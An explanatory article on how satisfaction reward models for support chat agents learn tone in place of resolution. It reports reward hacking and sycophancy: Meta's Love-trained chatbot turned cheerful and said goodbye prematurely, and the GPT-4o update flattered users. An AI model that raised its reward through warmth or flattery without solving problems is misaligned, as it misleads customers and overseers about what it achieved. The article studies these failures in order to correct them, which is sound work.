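# Removing tone and sentiment confounds from learned satisfaction reward models

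## What a satisfaction reward learns, and how tone enters it

A satisfaction reward is a model that predicts how pleased a customer will be with a support conversation, and its prediction is used as the training signal for a chat agent. It is a type of reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score a response or a conversation. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for good service, but customers do leave ratings, thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, and thank-yous. Customers want resolution, meaning that their problem is actually solved, but the model gets only the text of the conversation, including its tone. If warm conversations earn better labels, the score can rise with apologies, cheerfulness and thanks even when the customer's refund has not arrived. A tone confound is a link of this kind between tone and the label, which lets a reward model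 use tone in place of resolution.

In a support chat, "tone" can mean agent tone or customer sentiment. Agent tone is the emotional style of the agent's messages, such as apology, empathy, cheerfulness, or thanks. Customer sentiment is the emotional style of the customer's messages. It is distinct from whether the customer got help, since a furious customer may have received exactly what she needed. Training changes agent tone directly, because the agent writes those messages, and can change customer sentiment only through them.

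### From conversations to a score

Building a satisfaction reward starts with logged conversations and a label for each. The obvious label is a rating from 1 to 5. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other candidates: thumbs up or down, whether the user keeps chatting, the sentiment of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. The paper uses the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot.

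Ratings are honest in one sense, since the customer gives them, but they are scarce and lopsided. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analysed 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers rated 5.55% of them, and of those 3,911 ratings 2,755 were 5s. A common way round the scarcity is inferred satisfaction: a judge, which is a language model prompted to score a conversation, reads the transcript and estimates the rating that the customer would have given. Potteiger's judge, GPT-5.4, produced estimates that correlated with the real ratings at 0.47, against 0.36 for a plain reading of customer sentiment. That is better than sentiment and still rough. The judge caught only 31% of the conversations that customers rated 3 or lower. (Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose own platform did the labelling.)

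With labels in hand, the developer fits a model to them. The standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, uses pairs of replies to the same message, one of which a person preferred. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y after conversation x. The chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is then

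P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on this difference and has no term for why the person chose the reply. Anything the replies have in common therefore cancels out, while any difference between them, including tone, can determine the scores.

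Support logs seldom contain such pairs, because a customer usually sees one reply and rates one conversation. The natural tool for this data is a classifier that outputs a probability p that the conversation will get a top rating. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, which is −log p for a conversation that got a top rating and −log(1 − p) for one that did not. Han and colleagues trained their Love-reaction model with this loss. Training on single conversations instead of pairs makes the tone problem worse. Both replies in a pair answer the same customer with the same problem, whereas a classifier might compare a customer whose parcel arrived with one whose parcel was lost. Any regular difference between the two chats, including how the agent signed off, can then improve the prediction.

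### Training the agent against the score

The policy is the language model being trained to produce replies that earn higher reward. In the training loop that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the policy writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

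Without some restraint this can drive the policy into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over replies have moved from those of the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase reward. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, and a change in tone is probably a small move. A chat model already produces apologies and thanks readily, so writing more of them should increase KL only slightly, whereas learning to trace a missing payment may increase it much more. This is inferred from the formula and has not been measured here on support agents. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its reward without doing what the designers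 meant the reward to measure.

### Three routes from tone to the label

Tone can correlate with the satisfaction label because of confounding, a real effect of warmth on the customer, or leakage. A reward model trained on raw logs combines all three into one score. Distinguishing them matters because a correction that works for one can fail to change another.

**Confounding.** Fixing a customer's problem tends to make the agent close more warmly, and it also raises the rating, so warmth and ratings rise together even if customers don't care about warmth. Some kinds of tone may show the opposite pattern. Agents apologise most when something has gone wrong, so apologies could look harmful in raw logs.

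Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the general account. They treat replies as treatments and preferences as outcomes, as in a medical trial, and ask when observed data can reveal what would happen if someone changed a single feature of a reply. One condition is overlap: every combination of features must turn up in the data. Formal tone with a casual topic is one of their examples of a combination that hardly occurs, and in a support log the rare cells might be the curt success and the cheerful failure. (They reserve the word "confounding" for hidden differences between the people who rate, and file correlated text features under limited overlap.)

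Their experiment shows that the problem is easy to miss. They built training sets with varying correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following, and preferences that followed a fixed mix of the two. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples where the two features were negatively correlated fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The experiment used general chat data and two features other than tone, so applying the result to support chats is an inference. Still, a team that checks its satisfaction reward on held-out logs from the same help desk is running the first kind of test, which could miss the problem.

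To remedy the confounding, a team can break the correlation between tone and resolution. It can record resolution and compare warm with plain replies at equal resolution, or it can deliberately create the missing combinations of the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions like the second over passive data collection, and think that changes to the model's architecture have inherent limits.

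An agent's warm tone may itself cause customers to give higher ratings, even when the outcome is the same. Potteiger cites psychological research in which overall ratings depend partly on the respondent's mood at the time and give extra weight to how an experience ended. A kind sign-off could plausibly raise ratings by improving both the customer's mood and the end of the conversation. His own data do not test this, because he measured customer sentiment but not agent tone.

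If warmth really does raise satisfaction, then a reward model's higher scores for warm replies are not a statistical error, and more data or even a perfectly randomised experiment will only confirm the pattern. Controlling for confounders cannot settle how much the model should reward warmth, because that depends on the company's objective. A company may want to reward warmth in full because customers value it, cap the reward, or remove it because warmth alone does not solve the customer's problem.

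**Leakage** occurs when the customer's own words become the label, or when the model sees them while predicting the label. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mined feedback from 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT by giving GPT-4 a rubric for signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise and positive closure. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) likewise treats thanks in the user's next message as satisfaction with the previous answer, and reports that manual review matched the model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers were reading the same expressions of gratitude, so the agreement is weak evidence that the code worked. The first dataset is general chat and the second is coding chat.

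In a task-oriented dialogue from *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), a paper on estimating user satisfaction, the assistant says the requested dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. The example is labeled "satisfied" even though no booking was made, and the top-scoring reason for the label is that the user said "Thank you". Potteiger found the same courtesy in real support chats, where one customer wrote civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1. However, positive sentiment with low inferred satisfaction was comparatively rare in his data. Sentiment and inferred satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations, mostly because customers who sounded neutral or negative seemed satisfied.

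Customer sentiment that leaks into the reward can end up shaping the agent's tone, because a policy can write the friendly goodbye that tends to draw a "thank you" from the customer. Instructions to a judge can also put agent tone into the label directly. One satisfaction prompt in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) lists five things for the judge to consider, including whether the model was polite and its tone appropriate.

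To fix leakage, developers can cut the customer's closing messages out of the model's input, rewrite the judge's instructions, and take labels from something other than the customer's politeness, such as a refund record or the absence of a second contact about the same fault. Cutting the closing messages alone is not enough if gratitude is still the label, because the model will then learn which agent messages come before gratitude.

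### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of a top rating depends only on whether the agent solved the problem and whether its replies were warm, and that the satisfaction reward has learned these chances exactly.

| | Warm replies | Plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Unresolved | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Resolution matters more than warmth in this table. Solving the problem adds 0.60 for a plain agent, and warmth never adds more than 0.30. An agent that solves 60% of problems with plain replies earns an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.56. Making every reply warm, with no change in resolution, raises the reward to 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74. Keeping the replies plain and raising resolution to 80%, which halves the number of customers who leave with their problem, raises it to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68.

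Changing the agent's manner therefore raises the reward more than halving its failures. A plain-spoken agent would have to solve 90% of problems to reach 0.74. An agent with warm replies that solved only 15% of problems would earn 0.56, the same as the plain-spoken agent that solved 60%.

The table also shows that warmth adds more to the reward when the agent has not solved the problem (0.30) than when it has (0.10). Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one reply over another by e^(reward difference ÷ β). With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a warm reply over a plain one by about 2.7 in solved cases and by about 20 in unsolved ones, where the customer still needs something other than sympathy.

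None of this requires confounding, since the table compares warm and plain chats with the same outcome. Confounding would widen the gap. Suppose agents in the logs closed warmly in 80% of solved chats and 30% of unsolved ones, and the reward model cannot infer from the transcript which were solved. Warm chats then get a top rating 82% of the time and plain chats 38%, a gap of 0.44. Warmth itself accounts for 0.18 of that, the difference between 0.74 and 0.56. Adjusting for resolution would remove the other 0.26 but leave the 0.18, which is already enough for a worse agent to outscore the better one.

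Developers and researchers have proposed several fixes. They can measure tone and subtract it from the score, separate it inside the reward model, or train on the same answer written in different tones. They can also grade outcomes instead of predicting satisfaction. For example, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewards a support agent for checked factual claims and for meeting the customer's intent. Another option is to keep tone as a limited part of the reward. Developers and researchers disagree about whether tone is an error or part of the service, whether anyone can isolate it from the substance of a reply, and whether outcome grading avoids its influence.

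## Evidence that satisfaction labels and rewards follow tone

The fullest evidence that training on signs of user satisfaction changes a model's tone comes from an experiment Meta ran on its own chatbot. The chatbot is a general assistant, so applying the results to a help desk is an inference. The evidence from real support chats is about an earlier step, labeling. It covers how closely customers' ratings follow their tone and how readily people who build satisfaction scores count a thank-you as success.

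### Meta's Love-reaction experiment

Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction over the thumbs-up partly because it correlated more strongly with users returning. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the chatbot's messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

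Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so the researchers assembled a million conversations in which 10% of the final replies had one. They used these to train a classifier, starting from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. The classifier reads up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the reply. On 5,000 later conversations, it ranked a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten past versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in live use.

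The classifier learned only part of what earned hearts from users. When Han and colleagues read messages with hearts, they found encouraging messages, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. The classifier gave high scores to empathetic language and farewells, but was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It probably learned tone more easily because warmth is visible in the text, while checking a fact takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

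The classifier also gave lower scores to some correct refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only marginally. A satisfaction reward could likewise penalise a support agent for correctly refusing a request, such as a refund that falls outside the company's policy.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, varying only the weight of the Love score. For all three, they used a KL penalty and gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model.

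| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in live use, against baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Reply length, against baseline | | +1% | −2% |

For the live results, Meta ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Hearts are so rare that the aggressive version's 28% rise means only about 280 more per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for that rise is about 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, the interval is from under 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may send dozens. The aggressive version's gain is hard to doubt, but the moderate version's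 might not be statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

Users would have noticed the change in tone most. Replies became more cheerful, had more exclamation marks and scored as more positive on a separate sentiment classifier. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are very different from billing queries.

The trained models also learned to end conversations. Both Love-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish and the aggressive version says goodbye repeatedly. This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant chat.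 The policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the chat was over. That looks like confounding, whereas the extra cheerfulness may have pleased people in its own right. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 28% came from each.

Length explained almost none of the drift in tone. Learned rewards often favour longer replies, so the researchers checked beforehand that the Love score correlated only weakly with length (0.10). Replies hardly changed in length during training, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the problem. The KL penalty did not prevent the drift either, which fits the earlier argument that a chat model can change its tone without moving far from its original distribution.

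Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the raw scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's typical reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The loss is real but modest, and warmth may not have caused it, since giving weight to any third objective leaves less for the other two. Meta did not measure whether users got what they came for. The share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both Love-trained versions.

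Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model loses accuracy when trained on single conversations instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether annotators had preferred it. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs. This result offers limited reassurance about support logs, because every label still came from comparing two replies to the same prompt. An easy prompt therefore could not raise a reply's chance of getting a good label, as it can in a help desk's logs.

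### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

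The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with the other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI released the update after offline evaluations looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

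The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a version of the model with only the thumbs signal removed. Sycophancy is also broader than tone, since a model can agree with a false claim in flat prose. The episode is still a reason for caution about A/B tests. If the reward and the test both measure whether users are pleased, the test will tend to favor the same behavior that the reward wrongly encouraged.

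### Ratings and customer sentiment in real support chats

Potteiger analysed 70,450 real support chats from November 2025 to April 2026, limited to two-way exchanges of at least three messages. GPT-5.4 then assessed each transcript with separate prompts, none of which included the customer's rating or the other prompts' answers. One prompt labelled the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative, another estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and a third recorded whether the customer had reported a concrete problem.

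The satisfaction estimate has a correlation of 0.47 with the real ratings, compared with 0.36 for sentiment. This gap is unlikely to be chance, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.18. In practice, the advantage is fewer false alarms. Of the 3,911 rated conversations, 355 got a 3 or lower, and each method found about three in ten of these, missing nearly 250. But when the satisfaction estimate flagged a conversation as bad, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 29% for sentiment. The estimate therefore raised roughly 105 false alarms, and sentiment raised 260.

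Fewer false alarms clearly help with monitoring, but the misses matter more for training, because a reward built on these estimates would treat most of the badly rated conversations as if the customer had been content. Overall accuracy hides this problem because the estimates matched customers' ratings of whether a conversation went well 91% of the time, and labeling every conversation good would be just as accurate.

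The individual errors suggest why the judge misses so many. One customer wrote that a donation had gone out twice and that they had asked for a refund and sent proof, but had received no refund. They called it "a definite run around" and gave a 1. The judge had estimated a 4. It also gave a 4 to a conversation whose customer complained that the agent "did not understand the question", and to the one mentioned earlier in which the customer gave thanks over a failed refund. Potteiger attributes these errors to the customers staying courteous and cooperative, which the judge mistook for satisfaction. He picked the cases to illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how common it is. They do show that politeness can mislead a judge even when the judge is asked about satisfaction and not tone.

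The 44% disagreement between sentiment and estimated satisfaction includes 24,749 conversations in which the customer sounded neutral and had an estimated satisfaction of 4 or 5. These are hardly contradictions, since a fairly satisfied customer may write plainly. Counting only conversations with negative tone and high estimated satisfaction lowers the figure to 5,966 conversations, or about 8%. The 44% is therefore a good reason not to use a sentiment dashboard as a satisfaction dashboard, but it does not mean that tone contradicts satisfaction in nearly half of support chats.

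The correlation of 0.36 also doesn't establish a tone confound, because solved problems could account for some of it and the study has no record of outcomes. Its problem flag shows that a customer reported something broken, not whether the agent fixed it. Of the customers who sounded positive, 20,895 had reported a problem. The labelling scheme includes a field for the agent's tone, but Potteiger reports no results from it.

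All the chats come from one fundraising platform, and the customers who left ratings were somewhat more positive than those who did not, which limits how far the results generalise. Among health organisations, sentiment tracked the ratings slightly better than the satisfaction estimate did. Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, also has a commercial interest in the result.

### Thanks as a sign of satisfaction

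*WildFeedback*, by Shi and colleagues, lists nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, which it defines as the user thanking or complimenting the assistant. Experts labeled a sample of 50 general chats. Praise made up 30% of the satisfaction signals in the sample and gratitude another 20%. Compliance, where the user follows the assistant's suggestion, made up under 5%, although it is arguably better evidence that the answer was useful.

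Complaints were more specific. Half of the dissatisfaction signals were requests to revise an answer or repeats of the same question, and 19% pointed out a factual error. Automatic labelling missed dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. GPT-4 found 74% of the messages that experts had marked as satisfied but only 48% of those they had marked as dissatisfied. A reward built directly from such labels would reflect what makes people say thanks more than what was wrong with an answer.

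Shi and colleagues do not build a satisfaction reward model. In the main version of their dataset, the rejected reply is one that drew a complaint, and GPT-4 writes the preferred reply from a summary of what the user wanted, so a user's thanks does not directly make a reply preferred. Using the same nine signs as a score would risk rewarding tone.

*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* estimates user satisfaction from the user's own words in dialogues about bookings, information requests and film recommendations. A language model proposes short criteria, such as the user thanking the assistant for solving a problem quickly. Another model writes sample messages that fit each criterion, such as "Thank you so much!", and a program measures how similar the user's real message is to the samples. A simple statistical model then uses these similarities to classify the user as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied.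 This final model gets no direct information about whether a booking went through.

That helps to explain the odd verdict in the example about unavailable dates. The three top-scoring reasons all concern thanks or acknowledgement, and one is that the user was thankful for the alternative suggestion, even though the user had just turned it down. In another example, the user tells the assistant to go ahead and book a hotel that has no daily housekeeping. The message contains no thanks, but one of the top reasons for the verdict is that the user thanked the assistant for its patience.

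The researchers included thanking the assistant among the starting criteria for one of their three datasets, but this probably didn't determine the result. The method keeps a criterion only if it improves accuracy on held-out dialogues, and by the fourth round of the search the choice of starting criteria no longer made a detectable difference. Criteria about gratitude stayed because they predicted the annotators' labels. The annotators were supposed to mark a user as satisfied when the system had met the user's goal, so thanks may often be a real sign of success in these dialogues. The annotators may also have relied on the thanks rather than on whether the goal was met. The labels are difficult to train on because they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

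A more recent paper from the Alibaba unit behind the Qwen models, *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to score satisfaction with every chat session from 1 to 5. The method reads a language model's internal activations instead of asking the model to write a judgement. It first uses the model's untrained estimates of quality to find extreme sessions. A second model, told to consider tone among other features, then compares good and bad examples and drafts a scoring rubric. Human experts score 700 sessions with the rubric, and a small regression learns to predict their scores from the activations.

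The resulting scores agree well with the experts, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the experts were applying a rubric that started from a language model's description of a good conversation, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether users' problems were solved. The scoring instructions also give mixed conversations a high score if they end well and a low score if they end badly. This is sensible if the ending is a completed task, but it could hide a failure if the ending is a friendly exchange after a failed task. Sun and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a conversation contains no explicit feedback from the user, which suggests that the scores depend partly on such feedback.

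They propose it for monitoring and for A/B tests between chatbot versions, not as a reward model for training. Han and colleagues likewise suggest using the Love score to block releases that would lower it, though only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Choosing among a few versions by their score optimizes for it less strongly than training on it, which shapes every reply. Over many releases, though, a company that always ships the version with the higher score could still select for tone.

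### When "Ok thanks" counts as a resolution

Commercial support also uses thanks as a label. Intercom, which sells customer support software and an AI agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, but it doesn't require a check that the problem is gone. It counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", and it assumes a resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

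Silence is the looser of the two tests. Intercom says it charges when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. With an optional setting turned on, it also charges when a customer asks for a person, is asked for more information and then stops replying. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but a customer who gives up or phones instead may never trigger this correction.

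Potteiger's conversations ran on Intercom's software, and the customer whose refund failed ended the conversation with "ok, thanks" before giving a rating of 1. If Fin had given the last answer, the customer's reply would have matched Intercom's example of a confirmed resolution almost word for word.

If a developer also used the rule as a reward, an agent could learn to answer too early and avoid questions, even when the problem needs one. This is because the rule counts a conversation as resolved if the customer goes quiet after Fin gives an answer, but not after it asks a clarifying question. Meta's chatbot also came to ask half as many follow-up questions, but in its case because hearts tended to come at the end of a chat.

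Intercom describes the rule as a basis for billing, not as a training signal. Potteiger trained no agent, and Meta's and OpenAI's models were general assistants rather than support agents. It is therefore plausible but undocumented that a deployed support agent has learned from these labels to be charming instead of useful. There is also no count of how many companies train their agents on satisfaction.

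## The case for measuring tone and subtracting it

If a satisfaction reward model gives too much credit for warmth, the most direct remedy is to measure how warm each reply is and subtract that amount from its score. Agent tone is visible in the transcript, so a reviewer can check every apology the system counted, whereas checking whether the problem was resolved often requires records from outside the chat. The correction is a line of arithmetic between the reward model and the training loop, so developers can add it without retraining the reward model. If a company finds its agent too cold, it can halve the weight on the warmth penalty and train the agent again.

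The subtraction also takes little compute. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) removed length bias from the scores of about 300,000 replies in 30 seconds on a single processor, and found that a few hundred scored replies were enough to estimate the bias. The paper studied length and formatting, which a program can count almost instantly. Tone takes more work to measure because a classifier or a judge has to read every reply, but the arithmetic afterwards is the same.

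### Arena's sentiment control

The best-documented attempt to subtract tone comes from a leaderboard for general chatbots. Chatbot Arena shows a user two models' replies to the same prompt, and the user votes for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang worked out how to remove the influence of length and formatting from the resulting ranking in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the leaderboard, published that August. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

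A judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first labels the tone of the chatbot's replies, ignoring the user's messages and the mood of the subject as instructed. It chooses among five classes: very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful), positive (friendly, supportive), neutral (calm, factual), negative (slightly dismissive or frustrated) and very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). A program counts emojis, headers, lists, bold text and tokens (the word pieces that a model reads).

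Each measurement then becomes a difference between the two replies. For length, the difference is divided by the sum, so that 500 tokens against 520 counts as almost equal (−0.02) and 20 against 40 does not (−0.33). The last step is a logistic regression on the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight of that difference in the vote. Without the γ terms, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with one score per model instead of one per reply. The regression fits the βs and γs together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

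Chen and colleagues ran the regression both with and without length and formatting.

| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight with only tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Length | 0.238 | |

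Voters favoured warm replies in both versions of the regression, and emojis added nothing. But the gap between very positive and neutral replies shrinks by more than a third once the regression includes length and formatting, presumably because enthusiastic replies also tend to be long and heavily formatted. A team that subtracted tone alone would attribute some of the effect of length and formatting to tone.

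The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, positive replies 59%, and very negative replies 54%. Chen and colleagues attribute the last figure to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. The raw rates also include the effects of whatever varied with tone, such as length and the quality of the model, so they are a poor guide to how much to subtract.

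With tone and style controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result makes sense given Arena's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". This is consistent with the worry about satisfaction rewards, though the statement does not mention tone.

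Chen and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that positive tone may correlate with better answers. The sample replies LMArena printed for each class illustrate the problem. In the "negative" sample, the chatbot scolds the user for including a needless detail in a riddle about Sally's sisters, then answers seven when the answer is one. A user who voted against that reply may have disliked its tone or noticed the mistake. The "very negative" sample states bluntly and correctly that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

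The β terms do not remove this problem, because they control for each model's average quality, not for whether a particular reply was right. A help desk that ran the same regression with one β per agent would have the same problem. To separate tone from resolution, it would need to include each case's outcome in the regression.

### Subtracting the average effect

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a reward model. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on one measurable trait, such as length. They estimate the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of replies of about that length, using a smooth curve instead of fixed bins, and then subtract that average. On a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, correcting for markdown formatting improved 33 reward models by an average of 1.86 points. Correcting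 for length, combined with a small flat length penalty, gained 3.11 points.

The method assumes that replies with more of the trait are no better on average than replies with less. That assumption may be tolerable for bullet points. But support agents tend to close warmly when they have solved the problem, so warm replies are better on average, and the method would subtract part of the credit for solving it.

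The earlier invented example, in which an agent solves 60% of problems, illustrates the damage. Warmth adds 0.10 to the reward when the agent solves the problem and 0.30 when it doesn't, an average of 0.18. Suppose the team knows this average exactly and subtracts it from every warm reply.

| | Warm, original | Warm, after subtracting 0.18 | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
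| Unresolved | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

A warm reply now scores 0.08 less than a plain one when the agent has solved the problem and 0.12 more when it has not. With the KL weight β at 0.1, as before, training would cut the odds of a warm reply by more than half when the problem is solved and multiply them by about 3.3 when it is not.

The subtraction still helps. An agent can now gain at most 0.05 from tone alone, by being warm only when it fails, while solving 80% of problems in plain language still gains 0.12. A less capable agent must now solve 50% of problems, up from 15%, to tie with a plain-spoken agent that solves 60%. A flat penalty therefore ranks agents correctly when the difference in problems solved is large, but it still rewards apologizing without solving the problem.

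Subtracting a different fixed amount for warmth would not fix this. If the amount is below 0.10, warmth still raises the reward in every case. Between 0.10 and 0.30, warmth raises the reward only when the agent fails. Above 0.30, it never does, so the agent has a reason to drop warmth even when it has good news. An exact correction would subtract 0.10 when the agent succeeds and 0.30 when it fails, but a team that knows whether the agent solved the problem could reward that directly.

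The team would make a larger error if it used the raw logs, because confounding widened the gap between warm and plain chats there to 0.44. If the team subtracts 0.44, warm replies fall to 0.46 in solved cases and 0.06 in unsolved ones, well below plain replies in both.

Han and colleagues suggest optimizing Meta's Love score only while the helpfulness score stays high, instead of adding the two together, but they leave this to future work. A help desk could similarly count tone only once the agent has met a standard for resolution, which again depends on measuring resolution.

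### Charging for phrases

A company can also skip the regression and charge the agent for particular expressions. If n(y) is the number of apologies, say, in reply y, the adjusted reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · n(y),

where λ is the price of each one. The detector can be as simple as a list. When the bots in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drifted towards polite, cheerful and supportive speech, the researchers measured the drift by counting phrases such as "I'm sorry", "thanks", "have a great day" and "happy". They used the lists only to measure the change and did not penalise the phrases.

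*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) provides a better set of categories for customer support. In its Wizard of Oz experiment, eight student workers secretly played the part of a customer service chatbot in 2,148 written conversations with 179 participants, who acted out problems with airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies. The operators labelled their own messages as they wrote them. The scheme has four emotional categories: apology (3.1% of messages), cheerfulness (10.6%), empathy (7.0%) and gratitude (2.6%). It has separate categories for practical moves such as explaining something or asking for information.

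Customers reacted differently to each category. After an apology, 23.5% of the emotion labels on the customer's next turn were gratitude and 7.2% were anger. Gratitude made up 27.2% of labels after cheerfulness, 11.3% after empathy, and 34.5% after explanations, the highest of the four. It therefore makes sense to give each category its own λ instead of using a single λ for "warmth". The λ values shouldn't be based on these percentages, though, because operators apologise when things are going badly, and they had instructions to steer a third of the conversations towards a bad ending. In addition, most participants were students playing a role, with no money at stake.

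Labat and colleagues mapped all the operators' messages by meaning and found that the emotional ones formed tight clusters. They attribute this partly to the small number of ways to phrase an apology. Such clustering should help a detector, but those operators had no reason to avoid detection. A policy trained against a list of emotional phrases gains reward from any wording that the reward model scores highly and the list omits, so "we let you down today" could replace "I'm sorry" without penalty. Lists also flag harmless uses of a word, such as "happy" in "if you are not happy with this decision, you can appeal".

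A classifier or a judge would recognise more paraphrases, but they make mistakes too. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier rated "It's good, however it has flaws" as very slightly more positive than "It's good".

Some apologies are owed. If the company has charged a customer twice, an agent that fixes the error without saying sorry has given worse service, and a charge on every apology would encourage it to do just that. The obvious answer is a free allowance, with a charge only on what exceeds it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, handles vague phrases this way:

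R′ = R · exp(−c · max(0, n − n_free)).

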